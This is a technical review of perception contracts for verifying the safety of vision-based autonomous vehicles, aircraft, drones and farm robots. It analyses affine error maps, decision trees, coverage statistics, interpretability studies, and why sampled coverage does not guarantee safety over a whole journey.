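The second row is puzzling because Hsieh and colleagues describe the two sets as test images, and new test images don't require new maps or radii. They may have refitted the model for the two-lane road. They attribute the higher scores on that road to the smaller variation in LaneNet's output, but if they did refit, better-centred maps probably helped too.

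Scores also rose with finer grids, and several cells of the 8×20 grid exceeded 90%. But with 300 images per cell and a Hoeffding margin of 6.2 points, a cell needs at least 289 hits to show with 90% confidence that its coverage rate is above 90%. The paper's introduction calls the system safe in the high-scoring cells because M is "likely to be an exact abstraction" there. This doesn't follow, because even a score of 96% means that 12 of the 300 percepts were outside M.

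All six score maps have a patch of low scores around the lane centre, where the requirement that the tracking error never grow leaves almost no room for error. Two variants of the tracking error support this explanation. When Hsieh and colleagues used only the offset as the tracking error, the low scores formed a strip along the lane centre, whatever the car's heading. When they used the steering rule's own combination, |ψ + arctan(K · d / v)|, the low scores formed a diagonal band where the offset and heading cancel out. In both cases, the low scores lie where the chosen error is close to zero, so they reflect the requirement more than LaneNet's performance.

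Relaxing the requirement to a limit of 1.27 on the tracking error removes the patch at the centre, but this is weak evidence in the network's favour because most of the radii are then infinite. Low scores remain in two opposite corners, where the car is at the edge of the lane and points outwards. A tight requirement does not convincingly explain them, because under the bicycle model even a car 1.2 m off centre that points 15° outwards tolerates a heading error of about 12° under the original requirement and 20° under the relaxed one. Astorga and colleagues later found that LaneNet often fails in such positions and that the controller then steers the car off the road. Their training images already contain examples.

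Hsieh and colleagues also ran the car in the simulator with three sources of percepts: LaneNet, perfect perception, and the model on the coarsest grid, which supplied a random point from M(x) at each step. They made 50 runs of 3 seconds each, starting 0.6 to 0.9 m off centre with a heading within 3° of the lane. LaneNet and the model deviated from perfect perception in a similar way. Their average tracking errors were close, and the true errors were closer to each other than the perceived ones were.

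This supports the affine maps but hardly tests the radii. Random points from a ball average to its centre, which is the map's prediction, so the average run mainly shows whether the map matches LaneNet's average output. The runs are also too short to show much about the lane centre, where the car would spend most of a longer drive and where M(x) can be empty. With perfect perception, a car that starts 0.9 m off centre is still 0.23 m off after 3 seconds.

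### Following rows of crops

The farm robot drives at 1 m/s between two rows of plants 0.76 m apart. A ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, estimates the robot's offset from the middle and its heading error. The robot steers by turning its whole body, at up to 0.5 radians per second. The robot is unsafe if it is more than 38 cm off centre, because it then hits the plants, or if it points more than 30° away from the row. Beyond that angle the network becomes highly inaccurate, and the robot may not recover.

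Hsieh and colleagues divided offsets up to 22.8 cm and headings up to 30° into grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells. They sampled the five corn and tobacco fields evenly. As in the car's score maps, finer grids do better and two corners score badly. The low scores near the middle form a band, as they did for the car with the same combined error function.

The corners are more informative. In one corner, the robot is 22.8 cm off centre and points 30° outwards. With the published constants, its combined error shrinks if it turns inwards by as little as 0.15° in a step. The network would have to misjudge the heading by about 31° to prevent this. Low scores in these corners therefore indicate large errors by the network, unless the optimisation imposed a further requirement.

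In this study, the procedure also worked with a different network, vehicle and steering rule. The fitting and test images came from the same five fields, so the results don't show whether a model fitted in one field works in another.

### Decision trees on the same two systems

In 2023, Astorga and colleagues tested their decision trees on the car and the farm robot with a tool called Perceptor. Each tree had to accept every safe percept in its region's training data. They used 24,144 pairs of true and perceived values in 40 regions for the car, and 7,733 pairs in 25 regions for the robot.

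A region is called safe if all its training percepts preserve the invariant. With a requirement that lets the car move freely near the lane centre, 30 of the car's 40 regions were safe. In each of the other 10, LaneNet had produced at least one percept that would take the car out of the invariant, so a tree could accept only some of the network's outputs there.

One version of the trees uses only the errors in offset and heading, and the other uses all four true and perceived values. For the farm robot, both versions succeeded in all 14 safe regions. In the 11 unsafe regions, the error-only trees succeeded in 4 and the four-value trees in all 11, likely because the same error can be harmless in one part of a region and dangerous in another.

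Astorga and colleagues compared the trees with affine maps on the car. They fitted both to images from one road scene and tested them on a scene with three roads. They scored each model by the share of percepts it classified correctly, which means accepting safe percepts and rejecting unsafe ones.

| | Trees that see the errors | Trees that see all four values | Affine maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a model, out of 40 | 38 | 33 | 40 |
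| Average time per region | 94 s | 98 s | 5 s |
| Average score, safe regions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Worst safe region | 99.0% | 98.8% | 71.4% |
| Average score, unsafe regions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 56.8% |
| Worst unsafe region | 72.3% | 80.9% | 0% |

The affine maps do nearly as well where the network works reliably, but much worse where it sometimes fails. Bad percepts shift the regression away from the good ones, so a ball around the shifted prediction may have to be tiny to be safe. In the worst region, the ball contained none of the safe training percepts.

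The averages in the table may slightly overstate how well the trees perform, because they leave out the 2 and 7 regions where the trees failed, which may have been harder than the rest. The safety of some trees is also unproven. The solver uses approximations and sometimes reports a counterexample that the tree already excludes. If it finds no genuine counterexample, Perceptor accepts the tree, though Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the tree safe.

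Unlike in the affine study, the car's speed also varied, between 2.5 and 3 m/s. Trees with all four values then succeeded in all 40 regions. Speed matters because a misreading that is harmless at low speed can be dangerous at a higher one. In one image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road and points towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the car's estimated position is in the left one, and the car keeps its heading. This preserves the invariant at low speed but breaks it at higher speeds.

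To test whether the trees generalise, Astorga and colleagues recorded new percepts from running systems. The car made 800 drives of 20 seconds, each yielding at least 400 pairs, and the robot made 400 drives of 10 seconds. Under the relaxed requirement, the car's trees classified 99.9% of percepts correctly in safe regions. In unsafe regions, they classified 80% correctly with the errors alone and 89% with all four values. The robot's trees classified 100% correctly in safe regions, and 83% and 99.5% in unsafe ones.

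These are strong results for new drives, but neighbouring images in a drive are so similar that the car's data are closer to 800 independent observations than to 320,000. Under the strict requirement, the scores fell to about 91%, and in one case to 54%, which is barely better than chance.

### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

The 2023 study by Li and colleagues moves from a car with 3 state variables to aircraft with 6 and 12. It uses one set-valued function for all states instead of an affine map for each region.

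The landing aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3°. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The racing drone flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic model of the group's laboratory. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the position and gives more weight to those that match the camera image.

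| | Landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Ambient light, fog |
| Target coverage rate | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Share of sampled percepts inside the final sets | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share inside along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

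The bottom two rows show that the algorithm, DaRePC, separates good conditions from bad ones quite well. Two of the ten landings in excluded conditions were safe, so it is somewhat overcautious. The flights are too few for a strong statistical claim. With 30 successes in 30 landings, the exact bound gives a success rate of at least 92.6% at 90% confidence, far below what aviation would require.

The simulator sets normal ambient light at 1. The algorithm removed many lighting conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. Glare hides the runway when ambient light is between 0.95 and 1.1 and the sun is at about 14° to 23°. At the same sun angles, the algorithm kept conditions with ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6.

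The starting positions for these landings span only 10 m along the path, 10 m across it and 4 m in height. When Li and colleagues extended the ranges to 30 m along the path and 40 m in height, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead of a contract. All 30 simulated landings from the reported states and conditions violated the requirement, which is good evidence that the counterexample was real.

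The flights also violated the proof's assumption that M covers every percept. One of the 30 safe landings left the set of states computed by the reachability analysis, which would be impossible if the assumption held. In the drone race, 6.4% of percepts along the flights were outside M, so all but the shortest flights almost certainly break the assumption. All 20 flights nevertheless stayed within the computed states. The analysis allows for the worst permitted error at every step, whereas real errors partly cancel out, which leaves a margin that can absorb some percepts outside M. The proof does not establish how large this margin is.

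### Drones in formation

*Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that accounts from the start for how perception error can grow with distance. It covers drones that fly in formation and use feature matching without a neural network.

The model is a logarithmic grid. Its distances are powers of a number a greater than 1, so each is a fixed percentage larger than the last, and its directions are evenly spaced. The controller rounds each perceived position to the nearest grid point on the logarithmic scale. If the true distance r is itself a grid distance, rounding recovers it exactly when the perceived distance r̂ satisfies

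r / √a ≤ r̂ < r · √a

With a = 1.2, this allows an error of about 0.5 m at a distance of 5 m and 1.4 m at 15 m. In logarithms, the condition is that log r̂ must be within ½ log a of log r, so it resembles an affine model with slope 1, constant 0 and the same radius everywhere.

As long as the condition and its counterpart for directions hold, perception errors have no effect, because the controller receives the correct grid point. The formation then behaves like a known averaging algorithm on whole numbers, which always converges. For N + 1 drones, the expected number of updates is at most

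(Δ² / 8) · N (N² − 1)(N − 1) / 4

where Δ is the number of grid steps between the smallest and largest safe distance, or the number of directions minus one, whichever is greater. Five drones and 36 directions give a limit of about 6,900 updates if Δ is 35.

Hsieh and colleagues chose a by sampling 10,000 relative positions in a simulated neighbourhood and finding the values that cover 90% and 99% of the perceived distances. Fog made both values rise faster than exponentially, and the 99% value rose more. In heavy fog, a became too large for the safety theorem to apply. In one mountain landscape, the densest fog left only one matched feature, but the calculation needs eight.

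The convergence proof unrealistically assumes that the true relative positions always lie exactly on grid points. A real drone's relative position can fall halfway between two grid points, where a tiny error changes the rounding. The theorem also requires the starting formation's rounded distances to have the same product as the target distances, and a similar condition applies to the directions. In his 2023 dissertation, Hsieh replaced the logarithmic grid with plain intervals of distance.

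### Proving that a landing converges

An invariant ensures that an aircraft stays within certain limits but not that it returns to its planned path. Li and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with Lyapunov perception contracts. These require an error function V, called a Lyapunov function, to decrease whenever the system is outside the target set, for every percept that the contract allows. The system therefore ends up in that set.

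For the landing aircraft, V is half the squared position error in metres plus a term for each of the three orientation angles:

V = ½ ‖position error‖² + 5 · Σ (1 − cos(angle error))

The target set is V ≤ 6.48. The angle terms in V are never negative, so the position error in this set is at most √(2 × 6.48) = 3.6 m. The camera supplies only the position, because onboard sensors such as gyroscopes measure the angles.

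Li and colleagues tested the method on images from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in 2023, and on Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports under varying light and snow. For both sources, the algorithm found a contract and a set of conditions in which the aircraft provably converges if M covers the percepts. The Google Earth images show real airports instead of a simulated runway, but they are not photographs from an aircraft's own camera.

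The convergence proof does not guarantee that the aircraft reaches the target set before it lands. It guarantees only that V falls by at least 0.001 per second outside that set, or by 0.23 over an approach of about 230 seconds at 10 m/s. An aircraft that starts 4 m off its path with correct angles has V = 8, and at the guaranteed rate it would need 25 minutes to reach the target set. It would probably return much faster, but a proof about a landing should include a deadline. The 2023 reachability analysis includes one, because it checks the requirement at every point in time.

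### Newer applications and real vehicles

In September 2026, Miao and colleagues used the contract to correct percepts for safety while the car drives. The correction uses M in reverse to find the states that could have produced a percept, because checking whether the percept lies in M(x) would require the car's true state x, which is unavailable on the road. Suppose the set around the line 0.8 d* + 0.1 has a radius of 2 cm. A perceived offset of 0.94 m then means that the true offset is between 1.025 and 1.075 m. The correction picks the riskiest of the possible states and gives the controller the correct percept for that state.

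Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, rather than inverting affine maps. They used 5,000 pairs from the driving simulator CARLA. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, using LaneNet and the object detector YOLO. They combined three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with LaneNet and YOLO.

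The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. Its success depended strongly on the controller. It worked in all 15 scenarios with the simplest steering rule, 12 with a version of the Stanley controller and 6 with a third method. Miao and colleagues trace the 12 failures to moments when the inferred set did not contain the true state. On data not used for training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

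Their safety theorem also assumes that any control action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in the less risky ones. This is reasonable for braking but not for steering. If the car might be near either edge of the lane, steering right would be safe at the left edge but dangerous at the right.

Other groups use error bounds without affine maps. Whereas Hsieh and colleagues fix a safe set and measure its coverage, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) widens the error bounds for a taxiing aircraft to include more of the observed errors, until the safety proof fails. The original controller was provably safe from its starting state with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, a controller with different settings still kept the aircraft on the runway, so better steering can make up for some of the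 perception error.

*VISION-SLS* (2026) computes the path and the controller together, using a calibrated error bound. In a small-scale driving task with laser distance measurements instead of camera images, all its runs were safe, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee holds only if the error bound is valid.

There is little evidence from physical vehicles. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reports that a quadcopter landed on a pad at ten randomly chosen locations. The quadcopter used a learned error set to detect when its first position estimate was too uncertain, then moved and measured again before descending. Without the learned set, it landed far from the pad's centre. This shows that an error model can improve a landing, but ten landings are too few to establish a low failure rate.

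In January 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the strategy of Sayan Mitra, a co-author of the Illinois studies, was already helping to land drones on aircraft carriers, and that Boeing planned to test it on an experimental aircraft that year. The article gives no coverage rates or failure counts for either use, and the Illinois group's 2025 landing study and 2026 driving study still rely on simulators and Google Earth.

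## What a person can read from the fitted maps

In their 2021 preprint, Hsieh and colleagues want designers, testers and auditors to understand the model, so they can see both that the car is safe and why. The seven numbers for each region have plain meanings, but some are easy to misread.

### The seven numbers

| Number | Unit | Value for perfect perception | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁ | Metres per metre | 1 | Change in perceived offset for each metre of true change |
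| a₂₂ | Radians per radian | 1 | The same for the heading error |
| a₁₂ | Metres per radian | 0 | Effect of the true heading error on the perceived offset |
| a₂₁ | Radians per metre | 0 | Effect of the true offset on the perceived heading error |
| b₁, b₂ | Metres, radians | 0 | Predicted percept for a centred and aligned car |
| r | Metres and radians mixed | None | Distance from the prediction that the controller tolerates |

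A slope below 1 means the network underestimates changes. If a₁₁ is 0.8 and the car moves 10 cm sideways, the perceived offset changes by only 8 cm.

The off-diagonal entries a₁₂ and a₂₁ show how much the true value of one quantity affects the perceived value of the other. If a₁₂ is 0.5, turning the car by 10° shifts its perceived offset by 9 cm, even though the front axle has not moved. A system that measured the offset half a metre ahead of the axle would produce this pattern, so the entry can indicate a geometrical cause.

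How much an entry matters depends on the steering rule. For small angles the rule is roughly δ = ψ + 0.16 d, and putting the affine map into it gives

δ ≈ (a₂₁ + 0.16 a₁₁) d* + (a₂₂ + 0.16 a₁₂) ψ* + (b₂ + 0.16 b₁)

With perfect perception, the factors in front of d* and ψ* are 0.16 and 1. If a₂₁ is −0.05, the first factor falls by 31% and the car returns to the centre more slowly. The same value for a₁₂ changes the second factor by less than 1%. A person therefore can't judge how important an entry is from its size alone.

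The constant is a fixed bias only if the slopes are perfect. In the line 0.8 z* + 0.1, the constant is the prediction for a centred car, but the strip only covers offsets from 0.9 to 1.2 m, where the line lies below the true value. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the network places the car 10 cm too far to the right. Writing the line as 0.94 + 0.8 (z* − 1.05) avoids this mistake, because the constant is then the typical estimate, 0.94 m, for a car in the middle of the strip, at 1.05 m.

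The line means that when the car is 0.9 to 1.2 m right of the lane centre, the network's estimate is typically 8 to 14 cm too close to the centre, and the error grows by 2 cm for every 10 cm the car moves outwards.

An engineer would first check that the low slope isn't a sampling error, since 300 images give only a rough estimate, and then compare it with the slopes in other regions. If a₁₁ is close to 0.8 in every region while a₂₂ is close to 1, the likely cause is the conversion to a bird's-eye view. A camera height set 20% too low would shrink all distances on the ground by 20% and leave the angles unchanged. Correcting the height would then be better than retraining the network. If the slope is low only near the edge of the lane, adding training images from there is the more obvious remedy.

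The engineer could also correct the percept by inverting the line, which gives (z − 0.1) / 0.8. This makes the random scatter 25% larger, and the correction must use the line for the right strip. A percept of 0.84 m could mean a true offset of 0.93 m in this strip or 0.88 m in the neighbouring one, where the line is 0.9 z* + 0.05. Leaving the percept uncorrected may also be reasonable. At 1.2 m, the controller that corrects a fifth of the perceived offset moves the car inwards by 21 cm instead of 24 cm, which is slower but safe.

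The radius describes what the controller can tolerate. It is the number readers are most likely to misread, because it looks like an error bar, but a large radius is not a sign that the network is erratic. In this strip the radius is 1.05 m, although the percepts in the example lie within 2 cm of the line.

### Using the coverage map

Hsieh and colleagues colour each region by its coverage rate. They suggest using the map to improve the perception system and the controller, define the operating domain, and decide where expensive field tests are most needed. A reader can use the pale regions to find where to look and the residuals in each environment to help work out what to change.

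| What the engineer finds in a pale region | What to change |
|---|---|
| Small residuals and a very small radius | The safety requirement or the controller |
| Large residuals in every environment | The network, after collecting more images from this region |
| Large residuals in one environment | The network, with more images from that environment, or the operating domain |
| Small residuals around a prediction far from the truth | The camera calibration, or a correction of the percept |

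Changing the controller is the easiest option to try. The maps A and b depend only on the camera and the perception system, so they stay the same. The engineer only has to compute new radii and recount the hits with the stored percepts. Retraining the network means computing new percepts from the images, then new maps and radii, so the images are worth keeping.

But a new controller does not always help. In the one-dimensional example, reducing the correction from a fifth to a tenth leaves the radius in the outermost strip unchanged, because at 1.2 m any percept on the wrong side of the centre still steers the car outwards, even with the smaller correction.

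An operator can narrow the operating domain by weather and light, for example by deciding not to drive at dawn. Narrowing it by the car's own state is harder, because a car that starts in the middle of the lane may still drift to the edge. To exclude a region of states, the engineer has to prove that the car never enters it.

If an accurate sensor supplies the true state during test drives, the model can also serve as a monitor and raise an alarm before anything goes wrong. Astorga and colleagues found that checking a percept against their decision trees takes 0.003 seconds on average.

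### Behaviour without causes

Researchers in explainable AI would call the affine model a global, model-agnostic explanation. It is global because it covers the whole range of states, whereas a local explanation covers a single output, for example by highlighting the pixels that most influenced it. It is model-agnostic because it can be fitted using only pairs of true and perceived values, without access to the network's weights.

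The maps take the ground truth as input, not the image, so a person cannot tell from them why the network errs on a particular image. For example, a slope of 0.8 could come from the camera, the network, the curve fitting or the bird's-eye view.

To narrow down the cause, the engineer can take the correct lane-marking pixels from the simulator, pass them to the curve fitting in place of the network's output, and fit the map again. If the slope is still 0.8, the problem is in the steps after the network. If it rises to 1, the problem is in the network, and the next step is to look at the images with the largest errors.

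### Whether people understand it

The 2022 paper states that the model allows a "succinct English description" and refers to a later section for details. That section interprets the coverage maps but doesn't describe any fitted map in English.

The fitted maps are hard to read because they contain so many numbers. The 8×5 grid has 280, the 8×20 grid has 1,120, and the finest grid for the farm robot has 2,800. Finer grids have higher coverage rates but are harder to read. A drawing with one arrow per region, from the true value at the region's centre to the predicted percept, would show the typical error across the whole lane on a single page, though not the slopes or radii.

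*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) divides claims about readability into those about the model's form, such as the number of parameters per region, and those about what people can do with the model, such as predicting its output for a new case. Claims about form can be settled mathematically, but claims about what people can do need a user study. The aim that human designers can understand the behaviour of M is of the second kind.

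Few researchers test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database for papers on explainable AI. They found 18,254 and could identify only 128 (0.7%) that tested an explanation on people. They searched for certain words in titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some tests, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Some papers without a test argued that their method was explainable by design and did not need one, and researchers who use affine maps might be tempted to argue the same.

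The most relevant experiments concern formal specifications, which many researchers also consider inherently readable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules for a robot team in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, whether no plan could obey them, or whether some plan that obeyed them would lose.

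On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did especially badly when the rules permitted a losing plan, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found a winning one. The 13 people who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Whether the rules appeared as a formula, English text or a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text.

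In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this with active learning. Some of their 55 participants had to construct example plans before answering, and some of those also got feedback on whether their plans obeyed the rules. Accuracy was 65% overall, with no significant difference between the groups. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because there were now only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

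These results are a warning, but they don't show that people can't read affine maps. The participants had to consider every plan that the rules allowed. For M, the corresponding task is to check whether any permitted percept takes the car out of the invariant, and a solver does that. People still have to judge whether the requirement is sensible and whether the regions and environments cover what the car will meet, and neither experiment tested that kind of judgement. The participants' tendency to approve is still worrying, because a reviewer of a safety argument is supposed to find any exceptions.

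*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people without training in logic could use an interactive tool to write formal queries about a simulated driver and understand the results, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored part of a query.

Evidence on simple stand-in models is mixed. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study with 36 participants in which experts in the application and laypeople favoured a simple model of the whole system, while machine learning experts preferred to inspect its parts. It also describes a study with 100 participants in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied.

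In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people shown explanations that were more correct were not necessarily better at predicting what a simulated AI would do. Those explanations showed which parts of the input mattered, so the result may not apply to affine maps. If it does, a reader might learn no more from a more accurate fit with 160 regions than from a fit with 40 regions.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) is the closest match in form. It also divides the inputs into regions and fits a simple curve in each. Its model of bicycle rentals, for example, has one curve for the effect of the hour on working days and another for days off. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heatmaps. This suggests drawing the fitted lines for a few strips side by side instead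 of colouring a grid by slope. But the models had only about eight more curves than a model without regions, far fewer than a grid of 160 cells requires.

It would be easy to test directly how well people can read the affine maps. One group of engineers could use the numbers for a region to predict the percept for a car at a given position, and then look for a region in which someone had planted a dangerous bias. A second group could do the same with plots of the raw percepts.

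### Decision trees and image generators

The decision trees of Astorga and colleagues answer a different question. An affine map describes what the network typically outputs, whereas a tree describes which outputs are acceptable. Their paper prints one tree, for a car 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre that points 6° to 9° back towards it. With e_d = d + y for the error in offset and e_ψ = ψ + θ for the error in heading, it reads:

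- If e_d + e_ψ is at least 0.163, accept the percept only if e_d + e_ψ < 0.415 and y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859.
- Otherwise, accept it if e_ψ < 0.132.

Under the second rule, if the combined error is small, the network may overestimate by up to 7.6° how sharply the car points back towards the centre. The first rule is harder to put into words because it uses y + θ − ψ, which adds metres to radians and has no everyday meaning.

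A reader can also mistake a rejection for a sign of danger. The tree has to exclude all dangerous percepts, but it may exclude harmless ones too. For example, suppose a car is 1 m left of the centre and points 7.4° back towards it, and the network outputs 0.8 m and 8.6°. The tree rejects this percept, but under the bicycle model the car still moves inwards and its tracking error falls. The balls around the affine maps may also exclude harmless percepts.

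Most of the trees are small. Under the relaxed requirement, the error-only trees for the car's safe regions average 1.8 paths (routes from the first question to an answer). Trees are larger where the network sometimes fails, and one for the farm robot has 14 paths. An engineer has to look at the affine map, not the trees, to see that the network underestimates changes in offset by a fifth.

The approach of Katz and colleagues, which replaces the camera with an image generator, is even harder to read. The generator's environment inputs have no labels such as "fog", so a person has to vary them and look at the images to find out what they do. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) extends the method by joining the image generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one large network that covers several time steps.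 Nobody can read such a network, but it makes the proofs more precise. For a taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than the new method's.

Unlike a table of slopes, an image generator can show what a misread scene looks like. The LinearizeNN benchmark combines the two approaches. When the network's output falls outside the linear model's margin, the generator can produce the image that led to it, and an engineer can examine that image for a cause.

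## Why the fit does not guarantee coverage

A car that starts in I stays safe if the real percept lies in M(x) for every state x in I and every environment. The optimisation and the CBMC check establish that M preserves I, provided the regions cover I, but no step of the procedure establishes that M(x) always contains the real percept. If it doesn't, the proof no longer applies to the car, though the car may still be safe.

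### One proof for two very different networks

The four-point example shows how little the proof depends on the network. Its residuals were +2, −2, −2 and +2 cm. Suppose another network had residuals of +2, −2, −2 and +2 m, a hundred times as large. For true offsets of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m, it would output 2.82, −1.10, −1.02 and 3.06 m.

Least squares gives the same line, 0.8 d* + 0.1, because the residuals still cancel. The solver gives the same radius of about 1.05 m, because its problem contains the line, the steering rule and the equation of motion but no percepts. CBMC checks the same contract and finds no violation. But all four percepts lie outside M, and two of them cause the car to move past the 1.2 m limit, from 1.0 m to 1.22 m and from 1.1 m to 1.30 m.

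Only the test on separate images can distinguish these two networks. Li and colleagues set the radius from the residuals, so their set depends on the network, but they aim to cover only 91% of the sampled percepts.

In their 2021 preprint, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that replacing the network with M turns the problem of verifying the network into the problem of proving that M is an abstraction of it. They did not attempt that proof and offered statistical evidence instead. They also wrote that the definition of an abstraction "ensures" that M covers all possible percepts. In 2022, they renamed M an approximate abstraction, changed "ensures" to "requires", and described their result as a proof of safety under "a strong assumption". These changes corrected the claim but left the algorithm essentially the same.

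### How a percept can escape the set

Suppose the car is 1.1 m to the right of its lane's centre, and the network locks onto the next lane, whose centre is 2.9 m further to the right. The percept is −2.9 m instead of about 0.98 m, and the controller steers outwards:

d*′ = 1.1 − 0.2 × (−2.9) = 1.68 m

This breaks the requirement. For this state, M contains only percepts from −0.07 to 2.03 m, so the proof never considered −2.9 m.

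If the network makes this mistake once in 1,000 images, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. Without an example, the region can easily score 100%. For a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, the tester would need about 3,000 images from this region alone. The car takes ten images a second, so it would make the mistake about once every 100 seconds it spends in the region.

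A network with an error rate of one in 1,000 may always fail in one small patch of states and nowhere else, rather than at random. In a cell of 0.3 m by 3°, a patch of 1 cm by 0.09° makes up a thousandth of the area. The 50 images from each environment, spread evenly over the cell, would be about 4 cm and 0.4° apart, so such a patch could easily lie between them. In the errors that matter most, the network switches lanes and the percept jumps by almost 4 m. A sample well inside M therefore does not guarantee coverage for its neighbours, as it would if the percept could change only slowly with the state.

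The list of environments is another weak point, because the people who draw it up may leave conditions out. Hsieh and colleagues accept that they may not know everything that affects the image, and Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the main factors. Conditions can also combine, and *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a case with heavy rain and a partly hidden stop sign. Several models' average confidence that the sign was there stayed near zero over a substantial distance. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and few test sets will contain them all.

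In Akinwande and colleagues' image generator, each environmental input is a physical quantity with a stated range, so a reader can see which conditions a proof covers. This makes omissions easier to notice, but the proof still doesn't extend beyond those ranges.

Even when the list of conditions is complete, the car may meet those conditions in different proportions from the test. Suppose 1% of the test percepts fall outside M, and no combination of state and environment is more than k times as common in use as in the test. Then at most k% of the percepts in use fall outside M. For example, if the test samples six environments equally and the car drives in only one of them, two-lane roads at dawn, then k is 6, provided the car's states are distributed as in the test. The test contains no rain, so no such k exists for driving in rain, and the test result sets no limit on the share of percepts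 that fall outside M there.

The car's states can differ from those in the test just as much. With the line 0.8 d* + 0.1 across the whole lane, the car settles 12.5 cm left of the centre. If it stays within 1 cm of that position, it uses 2 cm of a 30 cm strip, so k is 15. Coverage of 99% for the strip then guarantees only 85% for most of a long drive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts make sense only if the distribution in use matches the one they sampled. In 2025, Peper and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet investigated perception contracts under a changed visual distribution.

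An attacker can choose the least favourable distribution of inputs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which specially designed patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Random sampling of roads and light will practically never produce such a patch, so even a perfect test score is no evidence of safety against one. According to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), only some patches mislead the network and cause unsafe driving, but an attacker can try many designs in private and use the one that works.

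### From a rate per image to a rate per journey

The proof applies to a whole drive only if every percept in it lies in M. If each percept falls outside M with probability at most q, the probability that at least one of T percepts does so is at most T × q. This union bound holds whether or not the misses are independent. The table gives the share of drives without a miss, at ten steps per second.

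| Coverage rate at each step | 3 seconds, guaranteed | 3 seconds, independent misses | 1 minute, guaranteed | 1 minute, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Nothing | 4% | Nothing | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 70% | 74% | Nothing | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 97% | 40% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 94% | 94% |

The simulated drives of Hsieh and colleagues last 3 seconds, or 30 steps. At 90% coverage per step, the union bound gives no guarantee for a whole drive, because 30 × 10% is more than 100%. The rate in the first column must also hold for the states the car is actually in at each step, and testing on uniformly sampled states does not show that it does.

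Misses are seldom independent, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. If 99% of drives had no misses and every image in the other 1% were a miss, those few drives would be far more dangerous than drives with a few scattered misses.

The one-dimensional rule exaggerates how far a car can move in a single step. In the full bicycle model, a car that is 1.1 m off centre and parallel to the lane moves only 12 cm outwards if the network reads the next lane instead of the car's own once. After three correct readings, it is again less than 1.1 m off centre. If the network keeps reading the next lane, the car is 1.94 m off centre after eight steps and 2.03 m after nine, which is outside its lane. With the same repeated error, even a car that starts in the middle of the lane leaves it after 1.7 seconds.

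At the same average error rate, nine misreadings in a row can be very rare or common. Suppose 1% of percepts are wrong. If the errors are independent, a run of nine starts about once in 10¹⁸ steps, or three billion years of driving. If errors instead last ten steps on average, with a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step, a run of nine starts about every four minutes. A test on separate snapshots would measure a 1% error rate in both cases.

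*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, considers hazards that arise from sequences of misperceptions, whereas the perception component works on one frame at a time. For example, a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle may also get that vehicle's speed wrong and turn left in front of it. The paper therefore calls for developers to provide an explicit formula that links the probability of a dangerous sequence to the probabilities of errors in single frames.

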